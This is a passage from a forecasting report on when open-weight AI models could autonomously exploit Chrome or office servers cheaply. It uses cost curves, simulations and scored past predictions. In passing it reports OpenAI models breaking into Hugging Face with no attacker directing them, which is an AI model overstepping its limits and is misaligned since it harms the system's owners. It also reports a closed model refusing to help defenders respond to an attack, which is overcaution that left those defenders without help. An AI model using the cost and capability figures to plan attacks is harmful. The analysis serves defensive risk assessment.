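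The October disclosures therefore show that serious flaws were coming to light quickly and that attackers tried some of them at once. They don't show that AI found the flaws or wrote the exploits, or that ordinary attackers were responsible. Part of the cluster could be coincidence, or one crisis could have prompted researchers to look for other flaws. To connect the cluster to cheaper exploitation, a forecaster would need to know how people found each flaw, how many systems attackers broke into, and how both compare with earlier flaws in equally common software.

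Lambert cites a newspaper report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. Their workload is a poor measure of harm, because preventing an attack can take as much work as cleaning up after one.

### Attacks that nobody has reported yet

Any comparison with recorded attacks undercounts recent ones, because some haven't been made public yet. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. NorForge's report came out 24 days after the website campaign began, but Anthropic didn't report the French-speaking activist's spring attacks until September.

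A rough model assumes that attacks happen at a steady rate from September to November 2026, and that half of those that ever become public do so within four months. Of the attacks that eventually become public, 22% would be public by the end of November and 77% by the end of June 2027. If investigators can identify the use of AI in one case out of five, 100 such attacks would give about four recorded AI attacks by the end of November and 15 by the end of June, even with no new attacks after November.

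The figures of four months and one in five are assumptions, but the bias exists. Forecasters should group attacks by the date they happened rather than the date they were reported, and compare periods only after allowing the same amount of time for reports to arrive.

The count will miss some attacks. Most of the AI cases above were discovered because an AI company saw its own model in use or because an attacker left a server exposed. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a properly secured private machine avoids both kinds of discovery. Riley says that agents acting without restrictions leave many traces on a victim's network. But when those traces show fast automated activity, investigators can't always tell whether a language model or an ordinary script produced them.

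This problem makes it especially hard to judge the effect of GLM-5.3. The website campaign ran on other models, and the cases in Anthropic's report involved Claude. If attackers using GLM-5.3 are harder to detect, we would see a lack of public cases whether there were few such attackers or many.

### Did GLM-5.3 make a difference?

A little over a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had visibly changed. He thought the model had reached the level of ability that made people fear Mythos Preview, but that the predicted disaster had not happened. He wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have led to "an acceleration" rather than a completely different level of risk.

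On 30 October, after the PHP2Shell and GitLab disclosures, Lambert qualified his argument. He still largely stood by it but was nervous, and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period of repairing software. He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which he expected people to cope with, and public infrastructure failing. He also noted that a working exploit is only one step towards harm.

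Sanabria argues that criminals have little need for new flaws because ones that are years old still let them in. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can reliably run a whole attack, but thinks a cost in the tens of thousands of dollars might deter them. The website campaign began nine days after he wrote this and cost about $5,000. It supports his expectation of quick adoption and suggests that cost is already a weaker obstacle than he thought, at least for websites.

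Sanabria was discussing a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which a model had to take control of a simulated company network. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra did so reliably, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did so occasionally. According to Sanabria, Booz Allen expects all models to pass within six months, by about March 2027. If that is right, attackers will have the reliable tool he describes before the middle of 2027. He points out, however, that a benchmark is much simpler than a real company.

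Anthropic holds that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases attackers' abilities, mainly because of the model's test results. Forlini reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned more generally that open models could lead to widespread and potentially devastating attacks. Others reply that defenders benefit more. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, a closed model refused to help the company respond, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

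None of these three positions comes with a dated forecast. The table lists our inferences about what to expect by 30 June 2027 if each position is right, and what would count against it.

| Position | Expected by mid-2027 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert: a difficult period, but no disaster | More flaws, more incidents and costly repairs, while essential services keep running | Ordinary attackers use open-weight models to cause long failures of public infrastructure in several places |
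| Sanabria: criminals don't yet need new flaws | Many AI-run attacks, nearly all of them using stolen passwords or known flaws | Several unconnected criminal groups use AI-built zero-days while old flaws still work |
| Anthropic: the release makes attackers much more capable | Individuals and small groups break into more victims and harder targets, and investigators find open-weight models on their servers | After allowing for delays, such attackers reach no more victims or harder targets than they did before the release |

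The positions overlap more than the tone of the argument suggests. A steep rise in attacks on unpatched servers by people working alone would be consistent with all three. Zero-day attacks by ordinary criminals would be evidence against Sanabria's position but not necessarily against Lambert's, since Lambert already expects more incidents. If such attacks stayed rare, Anthropic could still be right, because its September report says that AI help throughout an attack poses a greater risk than exploit-writing alone.

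More attacks after August 2026 wouldn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused the increase, since closed models and free attack programs also improved. The most direct evidence would come from the servers that careless attackers leave exposed. If investigators recorded which model each attacker used and what the attacker broke into, a forecaster could compare attackers who used GLM-5.3 with those who used older open-weight models or rented closed ones. This sample would leave out careful attackers, but it would include many of the ordinary attackers this forecast is about.

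## Combining the estimates into dated probabilities

A forecaster can date an attack that nobody has recorded yet by adding up the steps that lead to it. The sum has to be done for one cell of the grid at a time, because an exploit for an office server will be cheap long before one for a phone. For a cell about real attacks, it is:

> Date of wide use = first closed-model demonstration + open-model delay + wait for the price to fall + adoption lag

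If the question is only whether anyone could build the exploit at a given price, the sum stops before the adoption lag.

The evidence so far gives a range for each of the last three terms. Open-weight models have mostly trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and a cautious forecaster allows for ten. Costs probably fall by a factor of three to ten each year. Criminals take one to 12 months to adopt a tool once a novice can use it. The starting date is also uncertain, even though laboratories announce their results. For Chrome, there are at least three candidate dates.

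### Three possible starting dates

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five laboratory attacks that an unreleased research model had built "over the past few months". In the Chrome attack, loading one web page was enough to start a program on a Mac. A similar attack on Safari let a website read the visitor's data from other sites, such as email. The model also copied photos from a locked Android phone, crashed a Windows server remotely, and took full control of a Linux server without logging in. The two server attacks work only if the owner uses a particular network feature.

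The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) points out that outsiders can check the fixes but not how much of each attack the model built alone. Anthropic mentions "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" without saying what people did at each step. The Chrome result might therefore belong under "people directing agents" rather than "agent alone".

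The dates of the fixes also suggest that the ability is older than the announcement. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw in April and Apple fixed the Safari one on 29 June. If the same model found both, it could already do part of this work six months before Anthropic wrote about it.

For attackers who can direct agents themselves, the right starting date is earlier, 7 August. That date comes from XBOW's Chrome exploit, for which people directed agents running a publicly available model. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

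The earliest candidate is 7 April, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Claude Mythos Preview's results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the model had exploited flaws in every major browser and combined several to get past the sandboxes. If that included a complete attack on the newest Chrome, open-weight models would have gained the same ability between August and November, assuming a delay of four to seven months.

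Ament and colleagues tried to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3 during that period and failed. Either the delay for Chrome is longer than usual, or the April exploits were easier than attacking a fully updated browser. The delay may also be over already, because the unnamed browser that GLM-5.3 exploited in Anthropic's test could have been Chrome.

The example below starts from 27 October because Anthropic's post is the clearest evidence of a model attacking an up-to-date Chrome with little help. Every date would be nearly three months earlier if the example started from XBOW's exploit, and almost seven months earlier if it started from Mythos Preview.

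### A $1,000 exploit for Chrome

Suppose the event is that an open-weight model, working alone, can exploit the newest Chrome for $1,000. The table gives each step and marks the assumptions.

| Step | Value | Basis | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model demonstration | – | Published; human role unclear | 27 October 2026 |
| Open-model delay | 4 to 7 months | Measured on other cyber tasks | Late February to late May 2027 |
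| Cost of the first open-model exploit | $20,000 | Assumption | – |
| Attacker's budget | $1,000 | RAND's limit for a hobbyist | – |
| Yearly fall in cost | Sixfold | Assumption, within the measured range | – |
| Wait for the price to fall | 20 months | Calculated from the three rows above | Late October 2028 to late January 2029 |

The crossing-time formula gives a wait of ln(20)/ln(6), or about 1.7 years. Adding an adoption lag of 1 to 12 months would put widespread criminal use between late November 2028 and late January 2030.

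If costs fall sixfold a year, XBOW's bill of about $40,000 would drop to roughly $19,000 in five months, which gives the $20,000 figure some support. However, an expert directed XBOW's agents, so an agent working alone might need more attempts.

A forecaster who uses the $40,000 directly has to start the price decline in August, when XBOW spent the money. Waiting for an open-weight model before starting the decline would ignore several months in which computing got cheaper. From August, the price takes just under 25 months to fall to $1,000, which it reaches in late August 2028.

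The cost of human labour suggests a ceiling on what a criminal would pay for an autonomous exploit. Dolan-Gavitt writes that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build a full Chrome exploit chain. At $60 an hour and 160 hours a month each, that work would cost $230,000 to $346,000. A laboratory might pay more for a first autonomous exploit, but a criminal with access to such a team would have no reason to.

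### The assumption that moves the date most

We can test each input's effect by changing it and keeping the others fixed. If the delay is five months and the other values stay as above, the estimated date for the $1,000 exploit is late November 2028.

| Input changed | Values tried | Date of the $1,000 exploit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 7 April to 27 October 2026 | May to November 2028 | Almost 7 months |
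| Open-model delay | 4 to 10 months | October 2028 to April 2029 | 6 months |
| Yearly fall in cost | Tenfold to threefold | July 2028 to December 2029 | 17 months |
| Cost of the first open-model exploit | $5,000 to $100,000 | February 2028 to October 2029 | 20 months |

The cost of the first exploit matters most, and it is the only input nobody has measured. Laboratories and institutes have put far more work into measuring the open-model delay, but even a three-month error in that delay would matter far less than a fivefold error in the first exploit's cost.

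The date shifts just as much with the choice of attacker. A small criminal group with $50,000 can afford the $20,000 exploit as soon as it exists, in late March 2027, while a lone professional with $10,000 can afford it by mid-August 2027. A hobbyist who split the $20,000 with 19 other subscribers to a criminal service would not have to wait for computing to get cheaper.

The forecast also needs a carefully defined target. Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* discusses office and chat programs such as Teams and Discord, which contain their own copy of Chrome's code and can fall behind on fixes. For an old copy with known flaws, the $1,000 exploit probably already exists, since GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known Chrome flaws for $20.40.

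### Drawing many possible futures

The worked example gives a window of only three months, from late October 2028 to late January 2029, because only the delay varied. To vary every input, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, adds up the steps, records the date and starts again, perhaps 10,000 times. If 4,000 of those dates fall before the end of 2028, the estimated probability of the event by then is 40%.

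A small version fits on paper. Give each uncertain input three equally likely values:

- an open-model delay of 4, 5 or 10 months
- a first cost of $5,000, $20,000 or $100,000
- a yearly fall of threefold, sixfold or tenfold

Of the 27 combinations, the middle one dates the $1,000 exploit to February 2029, and 21 fall between February 2028 and May 2030. This window of more than two years reflects current knowledge more fairly than the single date does.

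Listing the combinations this way treats the inputs as independent, so a slow value for one often cancels a fast value for another. In practice, a single cause tends to affect several inputs at once. A much better open-weight model would end the delay and lower the cost of the first exploit, because more of its attempts would succeed. A chip shortage would slow the developers of open-weight models and keep prices up.

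If the three inputs were always fast together, middling together or slow together, there would be only three possible outcomes, at about 12, 25 and 60 months after October 2026. Compared with treating the inputs as independent, the middle estimate would hardly change, but the chance of an exploit within 13 months would rise from 1 in 27 to 1 in 3, and the chance of a five-year wait would rise by the same amount. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes a forecaster too confident, even when every individual range is right.

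Some inputs partly offset each other, which narrows the spread of dates. A long delay gives computing more time to get cheaper, so the first open-model exploit may cost less when it comes. An early one might come from a very large model that is expensive to run. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, about four times the size of GLM-5.3.

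A practical simulation draws an overall pace of AI progress, then draws each input from a range that depends on that pace. The forecaster has to judge how strongly to link the inputs, so it is worth running the simulation both with strong links and with none. If the results differ a lot, the forecaster should report both.

### A test on browsers that have already been attacked

Suppose a forecaster had used the same calculation on 7 April 2026, the day of Mythos Preview's announcement, to predict when an open-weight model would exploit a browser for $1,000. Adding four to seven months to that date puts the arrival of a capable open-weight model between early August and early November 2026.

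A natural starting cost would have been $20,000, about what Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD cost. If costs fell sixfold a year, the forecast would have put the $1,000 exploit between April and July 2028. Ament and colleagues published one for Firefox on 30 October 2026, 17 to 20 months earlier than forecast.

The error came entirely from the price, not the delay, since GLM-5.3's weights were due in late August, inside the predicted window. The OpenBSD runs were a search for an unknown flaw with no indication of where it was, whereas GLM-5.3 started from fixes that Mozilla had just made public. A forecaster should take the starting cost from the same kind of task as the one being forecast, or use a very wide range.

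If the cost of set-up is included, however, each Firefox exploit cost more than $16,000, so the cost has not yet fallen to $1,000 and the April forecast could still be right.

If Mythos Preview's browser exploits covered the newest Chrome, a forecast from the same April start would have put a capable open-weight model for Chrome at early November at the latest. The only published attempt at that target failed, so the forecast was possibly too early for Chrome, though it was too late for the other browser. The first cost therefore needs a wider range with a lower minimum, and moving every date earlier would be the wrong correction.

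The delay also has to be measured on the task being forecast. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and verifying flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a model from June. That suggests a delay of about two months. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, so using the two-month delay to forecast exploitation would give too early a date.

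For the Chrome example, we replace the three first costs with $1,000, $10,000 and $50,000. The lowest value allows for a repeat of what happened with Firefox. The highest is a little above XBOW's bill and above the $33,000 minimum suggested by GLM-5.3's failure. The other inputs stay the same, and the table gives the share of the 27 combinations in which the $1,000 exploit arrives by each date.

| By the end of | With the original first costs | With the corrected first costs |
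|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% | 33% |
| 2028 | 48% | 63% |
| 2029 | 81% | 89% |

The correction moves the middle date from February 2029 to August 2028, but it changes the earliest dates more. A third of the combinations now have no wait, because the first exploit is already cheap enough. The correction is based on one success and one failure, and it was easy to choose because the results were already known. It provides stronger evidence that an input is bad than that the remaining inputs are good.

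### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters score a probability by its squared distance from what happened, a measure called the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

> Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. A forecast of 30%, the midpoint of that range, gets a Brier score of 0.49 if such an attack occurs before 2027 and 0.09 if none does (lower is better).

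The score for the Centre's judgement depends on how "advanced" is defined. The hacker who used agents to attack 1,200 websites automated nearly everything, but the targets were ordinary. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws, which is advanced by most standards, but no attacker had directed them to do it. The judgement looks too cautious about how much machines would do alone, though it could still count as correct under a strict definition.

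Trend estimates went out of date even faster, since new models exceeded the trend implied by the revised doubling time that AISI calculated in February. AISI had called its curve a fit to past results and "not a future prediction", so this is more a reason for caution in extrapolating such curves than a failed forecast.

AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The first version had failed. A forecaster who dates an ability by a model's name can therefore be off by months in either direction.

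Forecasts of AI progress in general have also mostly been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected models to reach 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

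This is a good reason to shorten the estimates for steps that depend on what models can do. It has little bearing on the adoption lag, because training better models doesn't change criminals' habits. People who work on security have also erred in the opposite direction, as Uren did in June by calling the debate over Mythos moot.

Many other predictions can't be scored because they give no date. Hacktron expects that "eventually" anyone with patience and a paid account will be able to break into unpatched software, which no future event could contradict. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the non-profit SaferAI, models risk far more carefully, but it estimates harm at a given benchmark score. Turning that estimate into a dated prediction also requires a forecast of when models will reach that score.

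### Probabilities for three events

We chose the probabilities in this table by judgement, starting from the calculations above and adjusting them where the evidence justified it. All three events require an agent running an open-weight model to work without human help after the first instruction. For the real attacks, the attacker must also be a person or small group without state or laboratory backing, and investigators must publish confirmation no later than three months after each date.

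| Event | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office servers, real attacks.** The agent builds exploits and breaks into at least ten organisations. A government agency, security company or AI company confirms it. | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| **Newest Chrome, published test.** The agent builds a complete working attack for $1,000 or less in model costs, not counting set-up. | 25% | 55% | 75% |
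| **Newest Chrome, real attacks.** The attacker breaks into the computers of at least ten users. Google or the American or British cybersecurity agency confirms it. | 3% | 12% | 25% |

The attack on PaperCut and the website campaign both nearly qualified as the office-server event, but there is no proof that an open-weight model carried them out or that nobody steered it. Such an attack may well have happened already, so most of the remaining 25% for 2027 covers the chance that attackers keep their machines private and investigators cannot confirm what happened.

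The probabilities for the Chrome test are lower than the corrected calculation gives, because that calculation assumes that an open-weight model follows within ten months and that Chrome gets no harder to attack, and neither assumption is certain. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had reported 62 serious Chrome flaws that Google fixed by version 156, including 13 that let an attacker escape a sandbox. A later open-weight model can't use any of them against an updated browser. Someone also has to pay for the test and publish it. The best reasons to think these probabilities are too low are that GLM-5.3 exploited an unnamed browser and that people tend to underestimate AI.

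The 3% for real Chrome attacks is a product of three guesses. There is perhaps a 60% chance that an open-weight model can exploit the newest Chrome for $50,000 or less early enough in 2027. If so, there may be a 35% chance that an ordinary attacker uses one on at least ten people that year. If that happens, the chance that investigators catch it, trace it to an open-weight agent, rule out human help and say so in public is perhaps 15%:

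> 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.15 ≈ 0.03

The first two factors alone give a 21% chance that the attack happens, about seven times the 3% chance that it is confirmed. The 3% is the right figure for betting on the published answer, but a decision about whether to protect an office should use the 21%. The figures for later years come from the same calculation with a higher value for each factor.

### News that should change them

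A forecaster can decide in advance how far a piece of news should move a probability. The rule is easiest in odds, where 25% is 1 to 3:

> New odds = old odds × (chance of the news if the event is coming)/(chance of the news if it is not)

Suppose someone repeats Epoch AI's Chrome test with Kimi K3.1 Pro, spends another $100,000 and fails. That result might have a 40% chance if the $1,000 exploit will arrive by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance if it won't. The failure would halve the odds from 1:3 to 1:6, lowering the probability from 25% to 14%. A success for about $10,000 by the spring of 2027 might have a 60% chance if the $1,000 exploit will arrive by the deadline and a 15% chance if it won't. That success would quadruple the original odds to 4:3, raising the probability from 25% to 57%.

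| Observation | How to change the probabilities |
|---|---|
| An open-weight agent exploits the newest Chrome for about $10,000 by spring 2027 | Raise the 2027 figure for the Chrome test to 57% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro fails against Chrome at a cost of about $100,000 | Lower the same figure to 14% |
| Attacks on Firefox 159 and later cost ten times as much as before | Lower both Chrome rows for all years, because defenders are outpacing cheaper computing |
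| The strongest open-weight developers stop publishing weights, or outsiders can't restore hacking skills that a developer removed | Use a delay of ten months or more for Chrome |
| A criminal service supplies exploits for each new browser release and its customers use them | Raise the row for real Chrome attacks, and stop treating a hobbyist's budget as a limit |
| Investigators find an open-weight agent on the server of someone who broke into ten offices, with records showing that it worked alone | The office-server event has happened |

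Some news deserves almost no weight. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that, nine days after the release of GLM-5.2's weights, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to bypass the model's safeguards. Hackers would talk about a new model whether or not they later used it, so the ratio in the formula is close to one. Several news stories about one laboratory's announcement count as a single observation.

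The lack of a confirmed attack is also weak evidence that none took place. If no attack on Chrome has been confirmed by the end of March 2028, the event in the table counts as not having happened. But an attack would go unconfirmed 85% of the time, so the chance that one took place in 2027 falls only from 21% to about 18%.
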